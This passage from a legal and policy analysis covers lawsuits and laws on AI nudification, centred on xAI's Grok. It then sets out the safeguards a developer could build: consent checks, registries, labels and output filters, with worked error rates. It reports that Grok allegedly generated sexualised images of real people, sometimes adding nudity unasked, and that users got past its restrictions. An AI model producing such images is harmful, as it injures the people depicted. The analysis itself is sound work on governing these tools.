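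xAI then asked Pitts to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. It argued that three of the plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later revisions. In September Pitts refused both requests, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. By early December there was no reported ruling on whether any of the eleven claims is legally sound.

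### Why product claims come first

The design-defect claim is listed first for good reasons. It is the kind of claim that *Lemmon* allowed despite section 230. Liability is strict, so the woman need not prove that xAI was careless, only that Grok's design was defective and injured her. She also need not show that anyone believed the picture, that her face has commercial value or that a bikini is intimate. The claim suits a class action because the same design decisions affected everyone in the class.

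To support the claim, Berger Montague's lawyers allege that xAI left out safeguards that its competitors OpenAI and Google use, from filtering training data to checking finished images. They also quote Grok's published system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless its policies specified otherwise.

But courts developed strict liability for exploding bottles and faulty brakes, and they are reluctant to extend it to people who suffered only distress or lost wages. The woman's five hours of missed work are a weak basis for a strict liability claim. Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled, though in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app.

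Product law does not define what makes a fake image harmful. A design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and a judge cannot weigh the risk of a fake bikini picture without deciding how it harms the woman shown. A large permanent label would cure the defect if the only harm is that viewers are misled, but not if the harm is the use of her body without permission. A product claim changes who pays, but the court still needs one of the other frameworks to define the harm.

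### *St. Clair v. xAI* and the company's terms

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January. She says that Grok made and posted nude pictures of her, some based on photographs from her childhood, and that the company retaliated for her complaints by cutting off her income from X. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks AI lawsuits, her amended complaint of 3 February also begins with strict product liability, and adds negligence, defamation, misappropriation of her likeness and a claim under section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law, which lets people sue over sexually explicit fakes. Because Grok allegedly showed her nude rather than in a bikini, she can use a sexual-abuse statute that the South Carolina woman could not.

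The judge first refused St. Clair emergency relief but ordered xAI to explain why he should not grant it later, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). The court later decided to send the case to Texas. In July it declined to pause the transfer while she asked a federal appeals court to stop it, Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports.

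xAI has meanwhile sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms of service by going to court in New York. In August it asked the Texas court to keep that suit alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. No later ruling in either case had appeared by early December. The countersuit raises the cost of complaining, since a woman who sues over pictures of herself may have to defend a contract claim as well.

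Courts do not always enforce such clauses. PPC Land reports that on 13 August another San José judge, Beth Labson Freeman, refused to move an unrelated privacy case to Texas because Grok's terms were not conspicuous enough on its sign-up page and chat screen. The clauses also do not bind people who never accepted them, so the daughter whose father used Grok could sue wherever the ordinary rules allow.

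### Later suits, and a claim in Britain

Newer cases apply the same approach to other injuries and defendants. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X on 18 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok put her in bikinis and lingerie, removed her hijab and wrote a racial slur on her forehead. Her lawyers argue that removing the hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity". American laws on intimate images would not normally cover that edit, but a claim about Grok's design could.

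Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms in a class action on behalf of children, says it has added Stability AI as a defendant for releasing open-weight models that allegedly became the basis of nudify apps. Stability AI did not run those apps or see the photographs. If the claim succeeds, a developer could be liable for what strangers build with a model it no longer controls.

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon also sued SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February (Barmann 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office notes that SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

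In Britain, a Labour MP who had criticised Musk sued xAI in June 2026 over pictures Grok users had made of her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. Britain has no section 230, but its rules protect companies that host information provided by users, so xAI would face a similar dispute over whether Grok's output is xAI's own. English law has no general image right, so a claimant like her would turn to data protection law, which allows compensation for distress, and to claims for misuse of private information and harassment. Defamation would be a poor choice if the scene was obviously invented. No judgment in her case had appeared by early December.

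### Minnesota's ban on nudification

All these plaintiffs could sue only after a picture existed. Minnesota's legislature tried to stop companies from making such pictures available in the first place, with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. Only one legislator voted against it.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" an image or doing it for them. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The definition covers only images realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. The law also prohibits advertising such a service.

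A victim can recover up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish, as well as punitive damages. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The law exempts software that requires a user's own "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. It therefore does not cover a skilled retoucher who spends a week on a colleague's picture, or the maker of the retoucher's software.

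The ban probably covers the bikini reply, unlike the federal laws. It takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The state's lawyers accept that result, and say the ban applies when software puts a clothed man into a Speedo but not when a swimmer chooses to appear in one. The ban also covers the private nude, because the operator breaks the law even if no one shares the picture. A company that offers undressing software for download would be liable even if it never sees what users make.

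The realism test is harder to apply. Someone who orders a fake always knows it is fake, so the test must concern how the picture looks, not what its viewer knows. Yet the state's lawyers also claim that the test exempts all parody, because nobody reasonably takes parody as fact. This holds for a crude cartoon, but viewers may recognise a photorealistic picture as a joke only from its caption, and an image generator produces the picture before anyone has written the caption.

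### Whose speech is an image from Grok?

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. Its lawyers call the law an overbroad restriction based on content, which would trigger strict scrutiny, and object that a company can break it without meaning to. The definition might catch shirtless men, harmless swimwear and satire. Gizmodo describes one of xAI's examples, an AI picture of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. TechSpot reports another of its arguments, that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion. There is also no exception for people who want to nudify a picture of themselves.

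The state answers that the ban regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone expresses, so a more lenient test applies. A consenting adult can take a nude photograph without the tool, and a satirist can use Photoshop. xAI proposed relying instead on laws against distributing fakes, which Minnesota's lawyers compared to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. They also argue that the injury to dignity happens "at the moment of nudification", a position that Kirkpatrick defends and Keren-Paz rejects.

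They argue that xAI is not speaking, and describe Grok's image tool as something that only helps users create content. But if users alone create the images, section 230 should protect xAI, and Minnesota's law expressly leaves section 230 intact. The women suing in California need a finding that xAI itself helps create the images. Calling the images its users' work helps xAI's section 230 defence but leaves the company relying on those users' right to free speech, although its own terms forbid them to nudify real people.

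Victims need to argue that the toolmaker helped create the image, because Section 230 doesn't protect anyone partly responsible for creating content. They also need to argue that the company wasn't expressing anything, because the First Amendment protects people who are. A court could accept both arguments, since a company can help make a picture without expressing anything by it. No court has yet adopted this reading for image generators.

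Judge Donovan Frank did not reach the question. On 31 July he refused to block the ban temporarily because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted throughout the lawsuit. He found no irreparable harm to xAI and held that the public interest "tips steeply" towards the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The US Justice Department had sided with xAI, as Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports.

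On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the ban during xAI's appeal in a single sentence that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* (2026). In February the same court had refused to suspend Minnesota's election deepfake law because a challenger had waited too long. The judges may have thought xAI's three-month delay more excusable than the earlier challenger's sixteen months, or its free-speech argument stronger. No later ruling had appeared by early December.

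*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the law changed Grok in the state before the court suspended it in September. xAI's own evidence was that it could disable the feature selectively, which weakens its claim of hardship. But a company that has to switch off a whole feature in one state may well block lawful pictures along with unlawful ones.

### The European and British bans

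The European Union chose a different test. An amendment to its AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, added a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. It concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activity without consent. The ban has three parts:

- Nobody may put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to create such material.
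- Nobody may put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from creating such material.
- Deployers may not use a system to create it.

The second part is the relevant one for Grok and other general image editors. A company does not breach it merely because one user gets round its filters. Fines for breaching the AI Act's prohibitions can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

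The Act leaves some gaps. It does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so a man who makes a nude image for private use is not covered, but the app's operator is. The Act's prohibitions cover open-source systems, but it distinguishes a system from the model inside it, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights could argue that it has not put a system on the market. It is also doubtful whether an ordinary bikini edit shows "intimate parts".

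In December 2025 the British government announced that it would criminalise creating or supplying nudification tools, which it did through the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill became law in spring 2026, but a new offence of this kind has no effect until ministers bring it into force. The separate offence of creating a sexual deepfake came into force about eight months after it was enacted. Ministers described their target as apps built to undress people, which would leave out a general assistant like Grok.

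| | Minnesota | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a tool unlawful | It lets users nudify identifiable people without real skill | It is meant for such material or lacks reasonable safety measures | Its maker or supplier intends it for nudification |
| Does the law reach general image editors? | Yes | Yes, if their safety measures fall short | Probably not |
| Does a good filter protect the company? | Apparently only if it never fails | Yes | The question hardly arises |
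| Status in early December 2026 | Suspended during xAI's appeal | Applies since 2 December | Passed, with commencement left to ministers |

### Purpose tests and duties to take care

Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill also base a toolmaker's liability on the tool's primary purpose. Such tests give developers certainty and do not cover ordinary editors. They clearly cover an app that advertises "Undress Any Girl You Want", a slogan quoted to Minnesota's legislators. But they would not cover Grok, which has other uses such as restoring family photographs, although it produced sexualised images on a far larger scale than most dedicated apps.

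Courts could narrow that gap by judging a product's features and marketing instead of the product as a whole. In copyright law, a company that sells a useful device is not normally liable for what buyers copy with it, but in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the Supreme Court made an exception for companies that promote infringement. xAI advertised a "spicy" mode to subscribers. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon allege xAI built the mode for that purpose. A general assistant with such a feature could fail a purpose test even if its other features passed.

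Only a duty to take reasonable care, whether from negligence law or from the EU's ban, covers a company that never advertised nudity but did not bother to prevent it. The drawback is that developers do not know in advance how much filtering a judge will find reasonable, and the standard will rise as filters improve. Minnesota's rule is clearer but much harsher. If a user tricks a well-protected editor into undressing one colleague in a photo, the EU's rule would probably excuse the company, while Minnesota's would expose it to a penalty of up to $500,000.

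## What each framework would require a developer to build

Judges hear evidence from both sides and decide, long after a picture was made, whether it was unlawful. A company that runs an image editor has to decide within seconds whether to allow an edit, usually without knowing who is in the photograph or why the user wants to change it. The company behind a popular editor may make this decision millions of times a day.

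A developer can act at six points: when it collects training data, when a user uploads a photograph, when the user types a request, when the model produces a picture, when someone shares that picture, and when somebody complains. No statute sets out duties for all six, so the table shows what a developer would have to build if it followed each framework alone.

| | Likeness right | Property right | Contextual integrity | Defamation | Sexual-abuse law |
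|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Consent from recognisable people | Licences from them | No pictures taken from settings whose norms forbid it | No duty | Removal of known abuse images, perhaps of all nudity |
| Uploaded photo | Proof that the person shown agrees | A search of a registry of owners and licences | A record of where the photo came from | No duty | A check for whether it shows a real person, and a child |
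| Request | Refusal without consent, even for harmless edits | Refusal of anything the licence omits | A decision based on requester, relationship and purpose | Perhaps refusal of false accusations | Refusal to undress or sexualise anyone |
| Output | A check that it matches what the person allowed | A record of the licence terms | A limit on who can receive it | A label that viewers will notice | A block on nudity that the original did not show |
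| Sharing | Only as the person agreed | Only as licensed, with copies blocked | Only within the expected audience | The label stays attached | No sharing, and a block on known copies |
| Complaint | Deletion when consent ends | Takedown, with a counter-notice | An objection changes the rule for that person | A correction, and no repetition | Fast removal and action against the account |

Some of these checks are much easier to automate than others. Software can detect fairly reliably whether a picture shows a naked person, but it cannot determine whether that person agreed to the image, how the user knows her, or what a reader will believe.

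### Asking for consent first

The best-known consent system is the one OpenAI built for Sora, a video app it launched in September 2025. A user who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of their face and voice, which OpenAI used to check that the person was really there and to capture their likeness. The user then chose who could put them in a video: only themselves, people they had approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete any of these videos or withdraw permission.

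This is close to what Kirkpatrick's authority view demands, because the person decides in advance and can change her mind. But someone who chose "everyone" could not foresee what strangers would make. OpenAI soon let users add written restrictions, such as a ban on political videos, which moved the system closer to the specific consent that Benn requires.

The system excluded people who had not enrolled. At launch, Sora refused uploaded photographs of realistic-looking people, so nobody could use it for the bikini reply or the friend's edit. The exclusion had gaps. OpenAI initially allowed videos of historical figures, who could not enrol, and in October 2025 it stopped depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. The actor Bryan Cranston found his voice and likeness in Sora videos although he had never opted in, and OpenAI tightened its filters.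 Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, reported getting past the identity check within a day of the launch.

OpenAI called the feature "cameo" until the celebrity-video company Cameo obtained a court order against the name. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app, which ended the largest experiment with consent checks after only about half a year. News reports attributed the closure to computing costs and a change of business priorities, so it provides little evidence about whether consent checks can work.

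### Checking consent without collecting faces

Because people used Sora to make new videos, it could exclude everyone who had not enrolled. A photo editor with the same rule would be useless for most family pictures. The editor's operator instead has to find out whether the people in an uploaded photograph agree to the edit, and there are three obvious ways to do that.

The simplest consent check is a box the user ticks to confirm that the person pictured has consented. Honest users will read it, but a harasser can lie. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites one study in which fewer than half of nudification apps asked about consent at all.

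A company could instead compare the face in the photograph with a verified selfie of the user, which shows only whether the user is editing a picture of herself. The company needs no database of other people, and it can delete the measurements of the uploaded face immediately. But the check would block every edit of anyone else, including a parent's edit of a photograph of their child.

To allow edits of other people, the company would have to recognise them to check whether they permit the use of their faces. Software can detect a face in a photograph without identifying the person, but recognising someone requires converting the face into a numerical template and searching for that template in a database. These templates are sensitive data under the GDPR, and Illinois generally requires written consent before a company collects them. A stranger in a photograph has not given that consent,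 so the company would have to process her face without it to find out whether she permits the edit.

The database raises a worse problem. If it lists only people who refuse edits, those who least want a company to handle their faces have to give the company their face data. If it covers everyone, the company has built a database much like the one for which European regulators fined Clearview. A leak would also be hard to repair, since people cannot change their faces as they change a password.

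Large databases also produce false matches. Suppose a registry holds one million faces and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A photograph of someone outside the registry then has a 63% chance of matching at least one person in it. If the error rate fell to one in 100 million, the chance would be about 1%, but an editor that handled 10 million such photographs a day would still produce about 100,000 false matches.

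A developer who wants to respect likeness rights without running a recognition system must either refuse most edits of real people or take users' word that they have consent. A sensible compromise would be to check that the user is the person pictured only for edits that need strong proof of consent, such as realistic video of a person speaking, and to rely on other safeguards for the rest.

### Registries and YouTube's likeness detection

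A registry suits a property right more naturally, since owners usually have to identify themselves before they can license anything. The registry would record who controls each likeness, which uses they have licensed and when each licence ends. Software could easily check the dates, but it would have far more trouble deciding whether a request for "a cheerful message about savings" falls within a licence for "educational content about money".

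YouTube's likeness detection is the closest system in wide use, although it finds existing videos instead of authorising new ones. It opened in October 2025 to members of YouTube's partner programme, who earn money from their videos. A creator submits a government identity document and a short selfie video. YouTube searches uploads for her face and shows her the matches, and she can ask YouTube to remove any that AI has altered or generated. In March 2026 YouTube began offering the tool to some politicians, government officials and journalists.

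At launch, YouTube's likeness-detection tool looked for faces but not cloned voices, and YouTube warned creators that it might show them genuine clips of themselves. YouTube does not remove matches automatically. Its reviewers consider factors including how realistic a video is, whether it discloses the use of AI, and whether it is parody or satire. The creator's ownership-like claim therefore gets her a search and a review, but the reviewers' criteria come mostly from defamation and free-speech law.

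YouTube can show creators the videos that match their likeness because those videos are already public. An image editor could not do the same with private uploads. If a false match led the company to ask a registered actor about a stranger's holiday picture, the actor would see a picture the stranger never meant to show him.

YouTube also first offered the tool to people who already had an audience. The woman in the bikini reply could not have enrolled, and YouTube would have searched only its own site. A public registry open to everyone would be fairer, but it would hold many more faces and produce many more false matches.

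### Rules that depend on the setting

A developer who followed contextual integrity would not apply one rule to every photograph. A social network could do this better than a separate app, since it knows who posted a picture, who could see it and where the result will appear. X could, for example, adopt rules like these:

- People may edit photographs that they posted of themselves.
- Members of a private group may make harmless edits of one another's pictures, which stay in the group unless the person shown objects.
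- Strangers may not publish an edited copy of someone's photograph unless she has turned that option on.
- Nobody may make a sexual picture of another person without that person's specific agreement.

The first three rules would allow the silly hat in a group chat but not under a stranger's post. They don't require face recognition if the company relies on who posted the picture. But the rules fail when the poster is not the person shown, as with the office party photograph, so the company would also need a quick way for colleagues to object.

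Information about relationships can also mislead. One man nudified pictures of more than 80 women, three of whom testified to Minnesota legislators in February 2026. Jessica Guistolise had considered him a close friend for over 20 years, and he used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. He had been the best friend of Molly Kelly's husband for just as long. A system that treated trusted contacts more leniently than strangers would have given him more freedom. The relationship should therefore affect only harmless edits, and the ban on sexual pictures should apply to friends as well.

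Purpose is even harder to check. A user who asks to "make the outfit more summery" may be designing a swimwear catalogue or humiliating a colleague. The company could look at the user's earlier requests, any messages to the person pictured, or whether that person has blocked the user. Each signal would make the decision more accurate, but the company would have to monitor private conversations to get them, which may breach the norms it is trying to enforce.

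When a user uploads a file to a separate editing app, the company may have only the picture and the request, so it has to set defaults without knowing the circumstances of the people involved. Strict defaults for sexual and degrading edits and lenient ones for edits to hats and skies would fit most of the survey evidence. But the company would be writing the norms itself, which raises Diamantis's worry that companies will define the context in their own favour. A regulator could reduce that risk by making companies publish their rules and test them against what people who appear in photographs say they expect.

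### Labels and corrections

Under defamation law, the main danger is that viewers will believe a fake image is real, so the developer's main job is to tell them it is fake. The developer can do so with a visible mark, information attached to the file, or a signal hidden in the picture.

Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attaches a signed record to a file that shows which tool made or changed it. Anyone with suitable software can check the record for tampering. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and many websites remove it from uploaded pictures. Google's SynthID instead changes the pixels slightly, in an invisible pattern that a detector can find. The pattern survives ordinary cropping and compression better, but the detector works only on images from tools that use SynthID.

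Visible marks need no detector, but they are easy to remove. Within days of Sora's launch, websites offered to erase the moving watermark from its videos. The EU's AI Act now requires companies to mark synthetic images in machine-readable form, which should at least make hidden marks more common.

A mark can show that a picture came from a particular tool, but a missing mark doesn't show that a picture is genuine, because a fraudster can choose a tool that adds none. Platforms therefore have to avoid presenting unmarked pictures as genuine. Labels help satirists who want viewers to get the joke and news agencies that want to know where a file came from. They do much less to prevent fake endorsements, whose makers need to deceive viewers.

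Many people who make sexual fakes willingly label them. Ding and Suresh note that some even post the pictures with captions saying they do not really show the named woman. A safety policy that required only transparency would count such a picture as compliant.

The defamation framework would also require a company that learns of a false picture to label or remove it and stop its model from repeating the falsehood. Preventing repetition is easier with a chatbot that keeps accusing the same person of a crime than with an image editor, whose users can make a new fake from a different photograph. To block new fakes, the company would need to keep a record of the person and not just the picture, which would again involve face recognition.

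### Refusing one class of picture

A rule based on sexual-abuse law does not require the company to know who is in the photograph. The company can refuse to undress anyone, whether the user is a stranger, a husband or the woman herself. This denies some adults pictures they want of themselves, but the company needs neither a consent database nor guesswork about relationships.

A developer can apply the rule at several points. One is the training data, where removing sexual pictures gives the model less to draw on. Companies can search their data for images of child abuse by checking for matches in law-enforcement databases. No comparable database exists for sexual images of adults, because the same picture may be lawful or abusive depending on whether the person agreed. Removing all adult nudity would solve that problem but would hinder medical and artistic uses. Ding and colleagues cite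 research in which models could still generate child abuse images after developers had filtered the training data.

Filters on requests catch obvious wording but miss euphemisms. They also cannot catch nudity that a model adds without being asked, as Grok allegedly did with Taylor Swift. A check on the finished picture is therefore more important. For edits, the software could compare the result with the upload and refuse any picture that exposes a part of the body that was covered in the original. This follows Minnesota's definition of nudification quite closely. The check would not stop a picture of a colleague eating from a dog's bowl or a woman without her headscarf, so the developer would need further rules.

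### xAI's changes to Grok

xAI moved towards this kind of rule under pressure. On 14 January 2026, X's safety team said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The German broadcaster DW reported that this applied to paying subscribers as well. The class of forbidden edits was thus wider than the one in US federal law.

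As a second measure, X said it would block users from creating pictures of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where that was illegal, according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). It called the restriction to paying subscribers an "extra layer of protection". Payment records can help identify an abuser, but they do not prevent the abuse.

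Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* notes that users could still undress people in images after X introduced the measures. Fontana and colleagues collected their sample of Grok conversations after the restrictions began. In 3% of them, roughly 1,500 over five weeks, a user obtained a sexualised picture of a real person. The study cannot show what proportion of such requests X blocked.

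Ticong reports that xAI went further in Minnesota when the state's ban took effect in August, disabling nudification for users there and adding restrictions to Grok Imagine, its image tool. xAI also said that its moderation of editing requests from Minnesota had risen by more than 10%. That figure does not separate abusive requests from lawful ones refused by mistake, so it does not show whether the ban suppressed legitimate pictures.

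Restricting users in one state is an odd way to protect its residents. Under a restriction on Minnesota users, a man in Wisconsin could still upload a photograph of a woman in Minneapolis, while a Minnesotan could not edit a photograph of somebody in Texas. To protect the Minnesotans who appear in photographs, xAI would have to know who they are, unless it applied the restriction nationwide.

The federal appeals court's order of 2 October removed the immediate legal reason for the Minnesota settings. In that appeal, xAI said that Grok Imagine already had "rigorous protections" against such pictures, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI's complaint says that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests had followed.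 Minnesota's lawyers cite the same figures as evidence of how much illegal material the tool produces. The figures show that xAI catches many offenders but don't measure how many it misses.

### What a good filter gets wrong

Even a good filter can leave both victims and innocent users unhappy. Suppose an editor handles 10 million edits a day, 1% of them forbidden, and its filter stops 95% of forbidden edits but wrongly refuses 1% of permitted ones. Each day, it would let through 5,000 forbidden edits and refuse 99,000 permitted ones.

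| | Edits a day | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Permitted | 9,900,000 | 99,000 | 9,801,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 194,000 | 9,806,000 |

Each day the filter misses 5,000 forbidden pictures and refuses 99,000 innocent ones, so slightly more than half of its refusals are mistakes. Making it stricter would catch more abuse but also refuse more holiday photographs, and making it more lenient would do the reverse. The company can reduce both errors only with a better filter.

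The ratio gets worse as abuse becomes rarer. If harassers gave up and only 0.1% of edits were forbidden, the same filter would miss 500 forbidden edits a day but still refuse 99,900 innocent ones. More than nine in ten refusals would be wrong, and managers would be under pressure to relax the filter even though it had worked.

Persistent users are another difficulty. If each attempt at a prohibited edit has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 14 times has about an even chance of success. Suspending accounts after three refusals cuts that chance to about 14%. But if 1% of innocent edits are wrongly refused, an innocent user who makes 100 edits has about an 8% chance of at least three refusals. Human review before suspension would help, although reviewers would then see users' private pictures.

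These numbers affect which law a company can comply with. A company could meet a duty to take reasonable measures despite the 5,000 misses if other companies do no better. Under Minnesota's rule, each miss could cost up to $500,000, or a theoretical $2.5 billion a day, so a company would probably switch off editing of people.

In the same example, if every edit required consent and 40% of edits showed somebody who had not formally agreed, 4 million edits a day would be forbidden, most of them similar to the friend's edit. The filter would correctly refuse 3.8 million of them. The main drawback of a broad likeness right is therefore the edits that the filter refuses correctly, and a more accurate filter would refuse more of them.

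### Downloadable models

All these specifications assume that a company handles the request. People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, where they can remove any filter the developer supplied and there is no company to receive complaints.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 such models on the model-sharing site Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Almost all of them produced realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Users downloaded them 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. In December 2024 alone, uploaders added nearly 2,400 more.

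The number of downloads doesn't measure how many people used the models or how many pictures they made. One person may have downloaded dozens of models, and each can be used to make any number of pictures. The researchers could count only public models, so the total leaves out models that people trained for themselves or shared in private groups.

The researchers also examined 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, another sharing site, and judged from the names that 96% depicted women. The label "celebrity" was loose enough to include a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

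It is less certain how many of the models were for sexual use. Ding and colleagues describe most of them as sexual, but the tags in the original count do not show that. Makers tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy", 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate pictures to test what the models could do. The true share is probably well above the tagged one, but nobody has measured it.

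Civitai's rules at the time covered the sample pictures on the site more clearly than the models themselves. An uploader could advertise a model of an actress with innocent portraits, and people who downloaded it could use it to make other kinds of images. Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. The researchers still found 197 models of real people there, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

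Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts should demand evidence of consent before they accept a model of a person. A consent rule seems quite practical here because each model depicts one individual, whom the uploader usually names. The host therefore has to check only one permission and does not need to search a database of faces. Uploaders could hide the name, but other users would then struggle to find the model.

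Hosts could also concentrate on a small group of uploaders. All the Civitai models came from 2,804 users, one of whom had posted 975. About half had posted only one each, so the other half accounted for some 96% of the total. Civitai had been stricter about children, and the researchers found no models there designed to produce realistic pictures of minors, which suggests that a host can enforce a rule it takes seriously.

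Removing a model from one site does not remove copies elsewhere. After Civitai's 2025 ban, users moved models to Hugging Face. *Deepfakes on Demand* describes the market just before that ban, so its counts are not a guide to what each site hosts today.

Companies that never handle the images may still be able to limit the trade in them. Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind these images into 11 categories, from training datasets to payment processors. An audit they cite found that, of 85 nudification websites, 62 used services from Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Another investigation found apps that could digitally undress women in both major app stores, 55 in Google's and 47 in Apple's. Both companies removed dozens after press coverage. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had also threatened to remove Grok from its store.

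MrDeepFakes, a sexual deepfake site with more than 650,000 users, survived years of campaigns against it but shut down in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. This suggests that pressure on suppliers can work against a site that needs a stable address and a large audience. But only five of the 63 American state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed explicitly targeted technology companies, although Minnesota has since added its ban.

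None of these suppliers controls a model that is already on someone's laptop. A man who uses such a model to make a private nude of his colleague needs no account, payment or app store, so a duty on hosted services would not affect him. The developer could have hindered him only before releasing the model, by limiting what it learned or by not publishing the weights. After that, only a law against making the picture applies to him, and the police could enforce it only if they learned that the picture existed.
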